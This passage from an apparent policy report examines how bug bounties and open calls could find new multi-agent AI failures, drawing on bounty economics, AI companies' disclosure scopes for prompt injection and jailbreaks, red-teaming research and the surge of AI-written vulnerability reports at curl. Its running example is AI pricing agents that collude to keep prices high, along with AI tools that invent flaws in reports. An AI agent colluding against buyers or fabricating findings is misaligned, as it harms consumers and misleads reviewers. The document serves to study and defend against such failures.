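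Google had also given its Cloud products a separate bounty in October 2024, which may have attracted attention. When Wang and colleagues excluded all Cloud bugs, the total no longer rose. They note that a large grant to leading researchers in December may have drawn effort away from the remaining bounty, so this check could understate the effect of the rewards.

The results were stronger for the bugs that Google most wanted. Tier 0 bugs increased by 3 a month, and the estimated jump in July was 2.3 a month, which would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.03). The increase in Tier 0 bugs also remained when the researchers excluded Cloud. To measure how strongly people responded, they calculated elasticities:

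*elasticity = percentage change in bugs ÷ percentage change in average reward*

The table gives the estimated elasticities. An elasticity of 1 means that doubling the reward doubles the number of bugs. "High merit" is a label Google's reviewers give to exceptionally good reports, which are often novel.

| | Change in bugs a month | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
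| All bugs | +37% | +177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | +55% | +230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | +211% | +157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about +900% | about +125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

The percentages for Tier 0 are calculated from other figures in the paper. They imply a rise from about one bug every three months to a little over three a month, so the elasticity of 7.24 is based on perhaps 20 bugs after the change and very few before it, which is why its interval is so wide. The interval for high-merit bugs is also wide enough to include a weak response. The response for severe bugs was hardly stronger than for bugs in general, so the conclusion that higher rewards bring in valuable bugs depends on how one defines "valuable".

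The average reward is also an unreliable measure, because it is the average amount Google paid per bug. It rises when people find better bugs, even if the published rewards stay the same. In the two comparison bounties it rose by 76%, although the published rewards did not change.

Based on these averages, Google's monthly spending on the bugs in the study rose from about $53,000 to $202,000. If higher rewards caused the entire increase of 13 bugs a month, each additional bug cost roughly $11,500. This is far more than the average reward because Google also paid more for bugs that people would have reported anyway, but some of the money also bought better bugs.

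The increase came from a small group of newcomers and from researchers who were already taking part. About as many new researchers joined each month as before, but a few of them found far more in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of these few had moved from another Google bounty. Existing researchers also found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs, which suggests that they could have found them earlier but hadn't thought it worth the effort. Wang and colleagues suggest distinguishing professionals, who look for bugs where the rewards are highest, from people who come across a bug while using a product and report it for whatever reward is offered.

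Some of the professionals may have come from other companies' bounties, in which case those companies lost some of the help that Google gained. The effect may also have faded. Tier 0 and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later in 2025, perhaps because people had already found the easier ones. By then, other companies had raised their rewards and AI tools for bug hunting had become popular, so the researchers couldn't isolate the effect of Google's change.

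For an open call about AI agents, this suggests that large rewards could attract a few specialists and persuade existing entrants to try harder problems. It doesn't show that either group would find new classes of failure. Tier 0 refers to the importance of the product, and a bug in an important product can be a familiar type. High merit is a closer measure of novelty, but reviewers also give it for quality. Wang and colleagues mention an experiment by Ho and others (2015) in which higher pay for small online tasks worked when people believed that more effort would improve their results. Someone who doesn't know where to look for a multi-agent failure may not believe that, whatever the reward.

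### What bug hunters say they want

Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty*, asked hunters directly. They had 56 hunters list whatever affected their work, asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24. From the ratings they calculated a score for each factor, which can be used to compare any two factors in the same group:

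*chance that a hunter prefers A to B = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)*

Money was the top benefit, with a score of 0.191, followed by learning (0.170) and enjoyment (0.140). Reputation scored only 0.048. A hunter would therefore rank money above reputation about 80% of the time, but above learning only 53% of the time.

When hunters chose between programmes, scope (what the programme allows them to test) mattered more than the reward. Of the 24 interviewees, 15 preferred a wide scope, mainly because it gives them more places to look. Many also preferred technology they already knew. Both preferences could discourage hunters from entering a call about interacting agents, which might restrict them to one environment and require software that most of them have never used.

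The most serious complaint was slow or missing replies, which scored 0.130. Next, at 0.120, was dissatisfaction with the reply itself, usually because the organisers had paid less than the hunter expected. Unclear scope and duplicates followed. Tedious work such as setting up test accounts scored 0.050, although 12 of the original 56 hunters had mentioned it without prompting. Such work would probably matter much more to someone who had to build a whole simulated market.

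Akgul and colleagues recruited most of the people in the rating survey through their publicly disclosed bug reports, so the results mostly leave out people who tried bug hunting and gave up. The results also reflect stated preferences, which may differ from what people do. On TopCoder, only about a third of the algorithm contests offered cash, and the company's executives saw little difference in performance in the contests without it. TopCoder publishes a rating for each competitor, and some large employers ask applicants for theirs. Reputation may be a stronger incentive where employers use it this way.

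Organisers can offer learning as a cheap incentive. Of the 24 interviewees, 18 said they learned from other hunters' published reports. Hiding submissions until a call closes removes this benefit, but organisers could compensate by promising to publish every valid report and its environment soon afterwards. Quick replies would also help, and would probably cost less than a large increase in rewards.

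### Paying for new multi-agent failures

If an entrant is in it for the money, the reward has to cover the cost of all the searches that find nothing:

*break-even reward = cost of a search ÷ chance of being paid*

Suppose a search costs $1,000 in time and computing. A specialist with a 10% chance of finding a new class needs a reward of at least $10,000, while an ordinary entrant with a 0.2% chance needs at least $500,000. The risk that someone else reports the failure first would raise both figures. Few organisers could pay enough to attract ordinary entrants, but they could reduce the cost of a search. If a ready-made environment cut that cost to $20, the ordinary entrant would need a reward of only $10,000.

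An organiser who wants new classes of failure should pay mainly for those, since variants are easy to produce. A large reward for a new class and a small one for a useful variant would resemble Google's increase, which raised rewards most for its most important products. But if a judge decides that two failures have the same cause, the second entrant may lose nearly the whole reward, and disappointing decisions are already one of hunters' main complaints. Entrants will also have a reason to present variants as new classes. Organisers could publish worked examples of what counts as new before the call opens, and have a second judge review disputed cases.

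Paying for environments would help with the shortage of people who can build them. An organiser could reward anyone who submits a documented, working environment in which several agents interact, whether or not it has revealed a failure. Other entrants could search it for failures. This would also tie payment more closely to effort, which seven of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees thought was fair. But people may submit many trivial environments, or environments with the failure built in, like the Palisade entry in which the second AI followed a script. Holding back part of the reward until other entrants find a failure in the environment would discourage trivial submissions, but it would also give a dishonest builder a reason to plant a failure and tell a friend where to look.

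Organisers could also split the reward when several people independently report the same new class of failure within, say, a week. This would reduce the pressure to report first and give organisers more of the independent repeat reports they need for their estimates. A week seems reasonable for failures that take days of simulation to establish, though there is no research on the right length.

Sharing is easy to abuse, however. If two people find the same failure and split $10,000 equally, each gets $5,000. If one of them secretly submits it from three accounts, that person gets $7,500. Paying every finder in full would be fairer to the honest finder, but it would make copying even more profitable, and the organiser could no longer predict the cost. Giving half the reward to the first reporter and dividing the rest would limit this abuse but would bring back some of the race to be first.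 Organisers could also ask for complete logs, although someone who has copied an environment can produce new logs by running it again.

Bounty platforms already have barriers to careless or automated reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026), which examines how such barriers affect companies' profits, mentions submission deposits and HackerOne's "signal" requirement, which is based on a reporter's record. It also cites the January announcement that curl was ending its bounty. A refundable deposit would make it more expensive to submit copies from several accounts, but it would also deter newcomers who aren't sure that their finding counts. Some of those newcomers might have found a new kind of failure because of their different backgrounds.

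## What crowds leave unsearched

A large crowd can still miss whole areas if most of its members look in the same places. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* offers a way to check this by comparing the flaws that outsiders reported in Chromium and Firefox with those that the developers' own staff and tools found.

| | Chromium, internal | Chromium, external | Firefox, internal | Firefox, external |
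|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common weakness | Memory buffer errors | Expired pointers | Memory buffer errors | Memory buffer errors |
| Most affected component | Page rendering | Page rendering | JavaScript compiler | Page structure and HTML |
| Share in stable releases | 50.1% | 78.9% | 45.9% | 57.8% |

A memory buffer error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it. An expired pointer error occurs when a program uses memory it has already released. In Firefox, outsiders and staff both reported mostly buffer errors, but they tended to find flaws in different parts of the browser. Outsiders focused more than staff on stable releases, which ordinary users run, and reported more of the critical flaws.

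The researchers tested whether the two groups' reports differed by release, severity, type of weakness, component and programming language. All five differences were statistically significant in both browsers. When they looked only at stable releases, the other four differences remained, so those differences don't simply reflect outsiders' preference for stable releases. The researchers concluded that bounties complement internal teams. They argued that if outsiders had found the same kinds of flaw as staff, searching only internally might have been more efficient.

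This is good evidence that the groups search differently, but weaker evidence that staff would have missed the flaws outsiders found, because staff might have found many of them later. Also, with thousands of reports, even a modest difference between the groups is statistically significant.

Both browsers are open source, so outsiders could read nearly all the code that staff could, but the two groups still found different flaws. Outsiders who test AI agents usually can't see the agents' instructions or logs, so their findings probably differ even more from those of staff.

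### Flaws that attackers used

A bounty is most useful if it finds the flaws that would otherwise cause harm. The same researchers identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited, and compared them with outsiders' reports. All the exploited Chromium flaws affected stable releases, compared with 79% of outsiders' reports. For Firefox, the figures were 89% and about 58%. Exploited flaws were also rated more severe. In Chromium, 71% were rated "high", compared with 45% of outsiders' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% were rated "critical", compared with 26%.

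Exploited flaws and outsiders' reports were more alike in their types of weakness. Buffer errors were the most common type among exploited flaws in both browsers and the first or second most common among outsiders' reports. The clearest mismatch was in Firefox's XPConnect, which links JavaScript to the browser's internal code. Attackers exploited it more often than any other component, but outsiders rarely reported flaws in it.

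These samples are very small, so one flaw more or less changes a Firefox percentage by more than five points. The researchers couldn't test the differences in weakness type or component between exploited flaws and outsiders' reports, because some categories were empty. They warn that the results may not generalise.

The comparison may also make bounties look worse than they are. If outsiders report a flaw and the developer fixes it before attackers find it, the flaw never appears on the list of exploited flaws. A component that outsiders search thoroughly could therefore have few exploited flaws because the bounty worked. The list also omits flaws exploited in attacks that nobody noticed.

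For AI, the nearest equivalent compares the problems that companies accept reports about with the incidents that become public. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of public incidents involving the AI companies they studied, but only about 5% of companies accepted reports of such problems. The incidents come from a database that relies on news reports and public submissions, so it probably overrepresents newsworthy failures and might never include less visible ones, such as two pricing agents that overcharge everyone by a few per cent.

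### What AI companies accept

A crowd may miss a failure because the published scope excludes it, outsiders lack access to the systems involved, or the search costs too much.

Piao and colleagues studied scope by reading the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, with data up to August 2025. About 40% of the companies ran a bounty, while 36% had no public way to report a flaw. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned problems specific to AI. The table shows how often their policies put some of the main types of problem in or out of scope.

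| Type of problem | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its outputs | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (planted text that hijacks a model) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up information) | 1 | 6 |
| Other | 3 | 4 |

Companies were most willing to accept problems that breached the security of their own systems and less willing to accept problems with what a model says or does. The study has no category for failures between agents, though a few could be among the seven mentions under "other".

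The reasons companies gave for excluding AI problems would also make it hard to get paid for reporting price collusion. Eight companies wanted more evidence of impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, five said it wasn't reproducible and two said they couldn't patch it. A colluding agent is pursuing profit as its owner asked, and its owner benefits. The result varies between runs, and there may be no simple fix. A company could reject the report in good faith on any of these grounds.

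Piao and colleagues classed 115 of the 264 companies as "silent", meaning that they accept reports but their own policies don't mention AI problems. Such companies may still act on a good report. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed flaws of this kind although its policy doesn't mention them. But a hunter who sees only a 50% chance that a failure is in scope needs twice the reward to break even as one who is certain it is.

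Four of the companies that most actively encouraged reports about AI extended their scope to unknown or novel problems, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said its listed categories were "not exhaustive". An open call for new multi-agent failures needs a similar clause, because its organisers can't list failures that nobody has found yet.

The largest developers' programmes seem to offer little for failures between agents:

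- **OpenAI:** Besides the Safety Bug Bounty's catch-all for harmful actions by an agent, OpenAI may reward unlisted flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Price collusion mainly harms buyers, who may not use OpenAI's products at all.
- **Anthropic:** According to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for new jailbreaks that get its models to answer a set of harmful biological questions. Entrants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.
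- **Google:** The same post lists rewards of up to $20,000, including for attacks in which, for example, a calendar invitation manipulates someone else's AI system. This involves two accounts but only one agent. Google may also reward other security or abuse problems at its discretion.
- **Microsoft:** Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had updated its AI terms more often than any other company, mainly to refine how it grades and pays for reports. They don't describe any terms about agents interacting.

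The post is a second-hand summary and companies often change their terms, so a hunter should check the current rules before starting. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised the maximum for exceptional critical findings in its bug bounty in November. When the Safety Bug Bounty opened in March, its top reward was $7,500. Hunters who want the best-paid work will probably stay with conventional security flaws.

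### Access and the cost of searching

Anyone can buy access to two companies' models, but not to the private agents that businesses build with them. A shop is unlikely to publish its pricing agent's instructions, so an outsider has to guess them, and small changes in those instructions can change how agents behave together.

Developers can share much more with a dedicated team than with a crowd. In November, OpenAI announced a security exercise in which its staff and researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to look for weaknesses in the company's defences. A similar exercise for groups of agents could give the team private instructions and logs from real use. It would be hard to share these with hundreds of strangers, even under non-disclosure agreements. An agreement with one company could also stop someone from telling another company about a failure between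 the two companies' agents.

Cost is a problem for everyone, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of agents. For *n* different agents,

*number of pairs = n(n − 1) ÷ 2*

Ten agents form 45 pairs, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Each group could also meet in many settings, such as a market, an auction or a shared calendar. Many agents use the same underlying models, so testing a fraction of the combinations may be enough, but nobody knows how large that fraction is.

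A crowd can cover more of these combinations than a small team. If five specialists test ten pairs each without overlap, they cover 50 of the 4,950 pairs, or 1%. If 500 entrants test one random pair each, they cover about 475, or nearly 10%. But if half the entrants choose from the same five famous pairs, the crowd covers only about 5%.

An organiser could prevent this by assigning pairs at random and paying a small fee for each completed test, even if it finds nothing. This would cost more than an ordinary bounty, and the organiser would need to check that people had run the tests.

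### Collusion on someone else's marketplace

Suppose two furniture companies use AI agents to set their prices on an online marketplace that a third company runs. The agents use models from different developers. Their prices settle well above the competitive level, and buyers pay the difference.

It's unclear who is responsible for fixing this flaw, because five companies could do it. Either furniture company could change its agent's instructions, either developer could retrain its model, and the marketplace could limit how quickly sellers see each other's prices. The two furniture companies are also making money from the failure, whereas a company normally wants to fix a security flaw.

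Permission to test is just as scattered, because each furniture company can authorise tests of its own agent but not of its rival's, and neither can authorise experiments on the marketplace. OpenAI, for example, requires anyone who tests risks involving the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, to comply with the terms of any third parties involved. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*, researchers may also use only their own test accounts as victims and must not put real accounts at risk. The victims of a test on a live marketplace would be real buyers.

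The safest option is to build a copy of the marketplace and run both models in it. This could show that the models can collude, but not that the two companies' agents are doing so. The marketplace's operator could investigate the real agents through its price records, which outsiders may not have.

Whoever finds the problem then has to decide where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 channels for reporting AI flaws. The four run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accept reports only about those companies' own systems. The other eight accept reports about any system, and include the AI Incident Database and CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws. Researchers had repeatedly asked Longpre and colleagues where to report flaws involving several developers, and the answer was often to fill in several different forms. Longpre and colleagues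 found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

FLARE-AI presents a system of the same name that lets someone write one report and send it to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. A report has six required fields, though complicated cases can use up to 30. The system's designers first consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

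This would help with the furniture case, but it is better suited to the universal flaws that particularly concerned Longpre and colleagues, such as a jailbreak that works on many companies' models. Each company can test its own model for such a flaw and fix it independently. With collusion, a developer that tests its model alone will find nothing wrong, so someone has to bring the companies together. CERT already coordinates responses to software flaws that affect several parties and may be the best existing example to follow, though doing the same for collusion would require companies to cooperate over behaviour that some of them profit from.

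Nobody has a strong reason to pay for the report, either. Suppose it takes a $10,000 reward to attract a good search, and knowing about the collusion is worth $4,000 to each of the two developers and to the marketplace. The search is worthwhile because they would gain $12,000 together, but none of them would pay for it alone. Buyers would benefit too, but they don't run bounties.

The three companies could share the cost, or an independent funder could pay. An organiser doesn't need to own the model under test; Palisade's contest used an agent built on OpenAI's o3. An independent organiser could also define the scope around the interaction instead of one company's product, but it couldn't make any of the five companies fix what entrants found.

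The case is much easier if one developer supplies both models, because that developer can receive the report, run the two agents together and change both. It is easier still if one company runs all the agents, as in the groups that Reid and colleagues studied. The worst gaps in ownership are therefore between companies, and an open call run by one developer is poorly suited to filling them.

### Dedicated teams have the same gaps

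Hiring a red team doesn't necessarily solve these problems. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that AI red teaming concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks what happens when models, users and their surroundings interact. They also object to red teaming that starts only after a product exists. They point out that red teaming began as a way to challenge plans, and that some failures result from decisions made long before anyone writes code.

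They propose testing the whole system as well as the model, at seven stages from the first idea to retirement. At the design stage, for instance, a team would ask how components might interact unexpectedly. They want policy experts, ethicists and specialists in the relevant field to take part alongside technical staff. For a pricing agent, an economist might think to add a competitor to the test.

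Majumdar and colleagues make this case mainly from the history of red teaming and earlier criticism. They don't measure how much time red teams spend on single models, so they can't show how common the problem is. But OpenAI has organised its outside red teaming around open questions about a particular model, which fits their diagnosis.

A wider group of experts, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has since reached a compatible view in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). The Consensus calls red teaming "particularly difficult in multi-agent use cases", because the failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. It gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently. It recommends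 combining theory, simulation, attacks and field tests.

An accompanying report on managing the risks of agents adds that conventional adversarial testing assumes the attacker is a human user, not another agent. It repeats Hammond and colleagues' warning that commercial sensitivities can make it harder for companies to test their agents together. It also notes that no single organisation controls every part of the systems that agents run on.

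A red team has better access and guaranteed pay, and its sponsor can also change the scope halfway through if something unexpected turns up. That is harder in a bounty with published rules.

An open call does better where companies won't cooperate. Two rival developers may take months to agree on a joint test, if they agree at all. An entrant can buy access to both models and run them together, provided both companies' terms allow it. Organisers could ask developers to permit such tests explicitly, which would probably be easier to negotiate than sharing private systems.

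Open calls can also reach people who weren't looking for failures. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* points out that users may come across problems by accident, in more realistic conditions than a test provides. This could be especially valuable for multi-agent failures, because businesses whose agents deal with other companies' agents every day are already running the field tests that Bengio and colleagues recommend. A shopkeeper might notice that the shop's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent keep cancelling and reissuing the same order. But the shopkeeper would have only one side's logs and couldn't rerun the supplier's agent.

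## How a multi-agent failure is reproduced and judged new

Reviewers of software flaws follow a routine that could also work for failures among AI agents. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, describes the routine at curl, the data transfer tool he founded. The security team had seven experienced maintainers. Someone usually replied to a report within an hour, and several members then took between a few hours and several days to assess it. They quickly dismissed most reports and moved ordinary bugs to the public tracker. For the few real vulnerabilities, they agreed on a severity with the reporter and wrote a first patch, partly to check that they understood the problem.

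AI agents often have nothing to patch, so a judge has to confirm the cause of a failure by experiment. For example, an entrant might report that two agents setting prices for rival firms in a simulated market keep those prices far above the competitive level. The judge then has to rerun the simulation, check that the failure occurs only with both agents, measure the harm and compare the failure with known ones before deciding what to pay.

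### What a submission should contain

In software, reviewers struggle with reports that don't demonstrate the problem. For *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review...*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) asked 90 maintainers to rate the difficulties of reviewing. The lack of a working demonstration or test case came third, behind bug hunters who care mainly about money or official credit, and behind the pressure to review reports at all.

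A demonstration involving several agents needs more than code, because a small change in the set-up can make the failure disappear. A complete package would include:

- **Models and versions:** the exact version and settings of each model and the date of the runs, since developers change and withdraw models.
- **Prompts:** each agent's full instructions, including any text that the environment adds.
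- **Communication channels:** everything the agents can see of each other, such as prices, messages or shared files.
- **Incentives:** what each agent's owner wants, and whether the owners are rivals.
- **Seeds:** the numbers that fix random events in the environment, such as changes in demand. A commercial model may still answer differently each time, but seeds remove one source of variation.
- **Logs:** complete records of every run, including those in which nothing went wrong. If an entrant ran the market 200 times and sent only the three strangest runs, the failure would look far more common than it is.
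- **A control condition:** the same set-up with one change that should prevent the failure, such as replacing one agent with a simple program.

Assembling the package would have been a lot to ask of an unpaid entrant a few years ago, but AI tools could probably now do most of it. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, says that these tools now often produce good demonstrations of flaws in curl, and that this once difficult part of a reporter's work takes "just a prompt or two". But the AI-written reports he receives are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. He prefers reports that open with a brief explanation by a human, which an entry form could require.

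### How many times to rerun it

If a failure occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, *n* independent replays will all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs in 15% of runs, that probability is 44% with five replays and about 4% with twenty. A judge who gives up after five replays would therefore reject nearly half of the correct reports of such failures. A failure that occurs in only 2% of runs takes 149 replays to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

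Replaying a submission can take thousands of calls to a language model. Each run of Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment took about 600, so twenty replays would take 12,000. A judge can reduce this by stopping at the first failure, which brings the average to 6.4 replays if the failure rate is 15% and the limit is twenty. But a report of a failure that never occurs takes all twenty. If 300 submissions arrive and a third are valid, with failure rates of 15%, the valid ones take about 640 replays and the invalid ones 4,000. Organisers should therefore reject incomplete packages before running any replays.

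Seeing the failure once confirms that it can happen, but showing that it depends on interaction takes more runs. Suppose it appears in 3 of 20 runs with both agents and in none of 20 control runs. If the failure were equally likely in both sets of runs, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. With 6 failures in 40 runs against none in 40, that probability is below 3%. The judge could ask the entrant to do these extra runs and then repeat a random sample of them.

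### Why high prices don't prove collusion

Two agents can both charge high prices without coordinating. Their instructions may tell them to protect profit margins. Both models may have learned to add a fixed markup to costs, or may be too cautious to try a lower price. In a real market, costs may have risen, or buyers may care more about brand than price.

Several controls help to separate these explanations in the simulated market.

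| Control | Result that fits collusion | Result that suggests another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Make one agent the only seller | It finds the most profitable price | It prices badly even when alone |
| Replace the rival with a program that always charges the same high price | The agent learns to undercut it | The agent keeps its own price high |
| Hide all past prices from both agents | Prices fall towards the competitive level | Prices stay high |
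| Force one agent to cut its price for a round | The rival cuts its price too, and both later return to high prices | The rival doesn't react |

No single row can show whether the agents are colluding. For example, an agent might fail to undercut the fixed-price program because it still expects retaliation, and hiding past prices also removes information an agent needs to learn about demand. But if all four results fit collusion, it would be hard to explain them by a fault in either agent alone.

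### Measuring the harm

Economists often measure collusion with an index that compares the firms' profits with two reference points:

*Δ = (π − πN) ÷ (πM − πN)*

Here *π* is the observed profit, *πN* is the profit under normal competition and *πM* is the profit that a monopolist owning both firms would make. An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means that the firms earn as much as a monopolist. If the competitive profit is 100, the monopoly profit is 160 and the agents earn 148, then

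*Δ = (148 − 100) ÷ (160 − 100) = 0.8*

Very different behaviour can produce the same average index of 0.8. The agents might earn about 148 in every run, or they might earn the full 160 in four runs out of five and compete normally in the fifth. The second pattern suggests that something switches collusion on or off, so the judge should look at the index for each run as well as the average.

The index also depends heavily on the competitive benchmark. If the entrant has misjudged how the market works and the competitive profit is 130, the same observed profit gives an index of only 0.6. In a simulation, the judge can calculate both benchmarks from the demand formula. In a live marketplace, someone has to estimate them, and the agents' owners would probably dispute the estimates.

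The index also gives a different result from a comparison of prices. In the 2026 repeat of Fish and colleagues' experiment, the average price was about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. If both agents had charged that average, their profits would have been about 89% of the way from competitive to monopoly profit, because profit changes little near its peak. An entrant who wants a large reward will quote the higher number, so the rules should specify which one counts.

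Finally, the index measures what sellers gain, which is less than what buyers lose, because some buyers stop buying at the higher price. Other kinds of failure need their own measures, such as the share of fish stocks that agents destroy or the number of junctions they block. Each measure also needs a benchmark for what would happen if the agents worked properly.

### Comparing it with known failures

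Once a report has passed the first three tests, the judge has to decide whether the failure is a new instance, a new variant or a new class. Testing whether a remedy that works on the known class also works on this failure is more informative than searching for similar wording, which isn't enough because two failures can look alike and have different causes.

In the pricing case, the obvious comparison is with Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs, whose high prices seemed to depend on retaliation. If prices fall when the agents can't see earlier rounds, the cause is probably the same, and the report describes a variant of a known class of failure that deserves a small reward at most.

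Suppose instead that prices stay high until the judge also removes the estimated delivery dates, which each agent publishes and the other can read. The agents may be using the dates as a signal. That would need a different remedy, so it could be a separate class of failure. The judge would still have to look for earlier reports of hidden signalling, under other names and in other settings. The entrant could help by listing the closest known failures and explaining why their remedies don't work here.

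Judges won't always agree on such cases. *From Reviewers' Lens* offers some evidence from software, based on 9,942 public HackerOne reports, of which reviewers had accepted 8,542 and rejected 1,400. The 14% rejection rate isn't a good estimate of how many reports are invalid, since it leaves out reports that stayed private. But the researchers also found 259 pairs of reports that described nearly the same problem and received different decisions. The reporter with the higher reputation got the better result in 60% of these pairs, and the reporter with the lower reputation did in 25%. In the other 15%, the two had equal reputations.

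In one pair, the two hunters used almost identical demonstrations of clickjacking, which tricks users into clicking something they can't see. Palo Alto Software accepted the report from a hunter with a reputation of 8,342 and fixed the flaw. Kubernetes, a system for managing software on many computers, took no action on the report from a hunter with a reputation of 44, because the flaw didn't let an attacker change anything sensitive.

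Both decisions could be right, since the same flaw can matter on one website and not on another. HackerOne adds seven points for a resolved report and takes away ten for spam, so reputation is also partly a result of past decisions. The study therefore doesn't prove that reviewers favour well-known hunters. It also can't show how often reviewers disagree, because the researchers kept only pairs with different outcomes. Organisers should still hide entrants' names from judges, since this takes almost no effort.

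Curl now lets outsiders check its decisions on most reports. Stenberg (2026) explains in *Scrutinize our assessments* that maintainers label each public report as awaiting assessment, then give it a severity or mark it as "just a bug". Anyone can comment, and a convincing objection can reopen the case. An open call that hides submissions until it closes could let outsiders check its decisions after that, before it pays the largest rewards.

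### When AI writes the reports

All this assumes that judges have time to read carefully, which curl's maintainers increasingly lacked in 2025. The share of reports they confirmed as vulnerabilities fell from above 15% to below 5%, as people sent in AI-written accounts of flaws that didn't exist. The slides for Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examine one such report, in which the supposedly flawed function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

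Other programmes changed soon afterwards:

- **Bugcrowd** received more than four times as many submissions during three weeks in March, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.
- **The Internet Bug Bounty**, a donation-funded pool that paid for flaws in open-source software, stopped taking submissions at the end of March. In Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*, HackerOne said that AI had shifted the balance between finding flaws and fixing them.
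- **Node.js**, which runs JavaScript on servers, had relied on that pool. Node.js still accepts reports but no longer pays for them.
- **Nextcloud**, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments in April. heise online's *Due to AI* reports that it accepts AI-assisted findings only if the reporter has checked them by hand and can prove them with screenshots.
- **Google** stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its bounty for open-source software, as Slashdot also reports.

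Nextcloud and Bugcrowd were dealing with bad reports, which stricter entry rules can reduce. But the Internet Bug Bounty had more real flaws than volunteers could fix, and stricter rules don't help much with that.

At curl, the first problem has largely given way to the second. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of an April post by Stenberg, says that the share of reports confirmed had returned to about 15–16% while the number of reports had doubled again. By October, Stenberg considered invented reports "practically gone", although all of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI.

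Curl had also stopped paying for reports, so we can't tell from curl alone whether the reports improved because models got better or because the payments ended. But Tarreau described a similar change at the Linux kernel, and a poll by Stenberg found it at dozens of other projects, so better models are probably the main reason.

Good reports take longer to process than bad ones. Stenberg wrote in his slides that each issue takes hours to days of work, and in his weekly email of 24 October he reported about ten new submissions a day. At four hours each, they would take 40 hours of work a day, enough to occupy five people full time.

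To cope, curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg wrote afterwards that they felt relieved within days and that no emergency had followed. In late October, they began handling reports of low and medium severity in public so that more people could help. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that over 90% of submissions in recent years were clearly below high severity.

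curl could not safely ignore the flood of reports. One of the 22 vulnerabilities fixed in the October release was its first of high severity since 2023. The maintainers learned of it from a report and brought the release forward by a few weeks to fix it. An open call for new failures depends even more on rare finds like this. Running the call in short rounds, with time for judging after each, would also give reviewers a break without leaving the best submission unread.

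### Correct but unimportant

AI-written reports are now better at describing a fault than at judging whether it matters. In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which uses AI to check open-source projects for security flaws, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
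| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last finding had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described. But 41 of the 45 identified a real issue. Among all the reports curl received earlier in the year, only about 43% were ordinary bugs. Part of the difference may be because the maintainers had recently become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability.

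Many of the faults that AI finds in curl involve strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. The same will surely happen with groups of agents, because an AI tool can generate thousands of artificial markets and negotiations, and some will produce bad outcomes only because their rules are absurd. Organisers could ask entrants to name a realistic use of the agents in which the failure would occur.

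Judges shouldn't apply the realism test too strictly, because companies have only begun to connect their agents, and a set-up that looks odd today may be common in two years. It would be safer to score realism separately from novelty and give some reward to a new class of failure even if its setting is unlikely. Entrants will exaggerate the harm in any case. Stenberg says it is "basically unheard of" for a researcher to understate a problem.

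### Can AI judge what is new?

If AI can write thousands of submissions, organisers will want AI to read them too, but the results so far are mixed. *From Reviewers' Lens* found that GPT-5 agreed with human reviewers 82% of the time when sorting HackerOne reports into valid and invalid. Accepting every report would have produced about 86% agreement. GPT-5 caught only 28% of the invalid reports.

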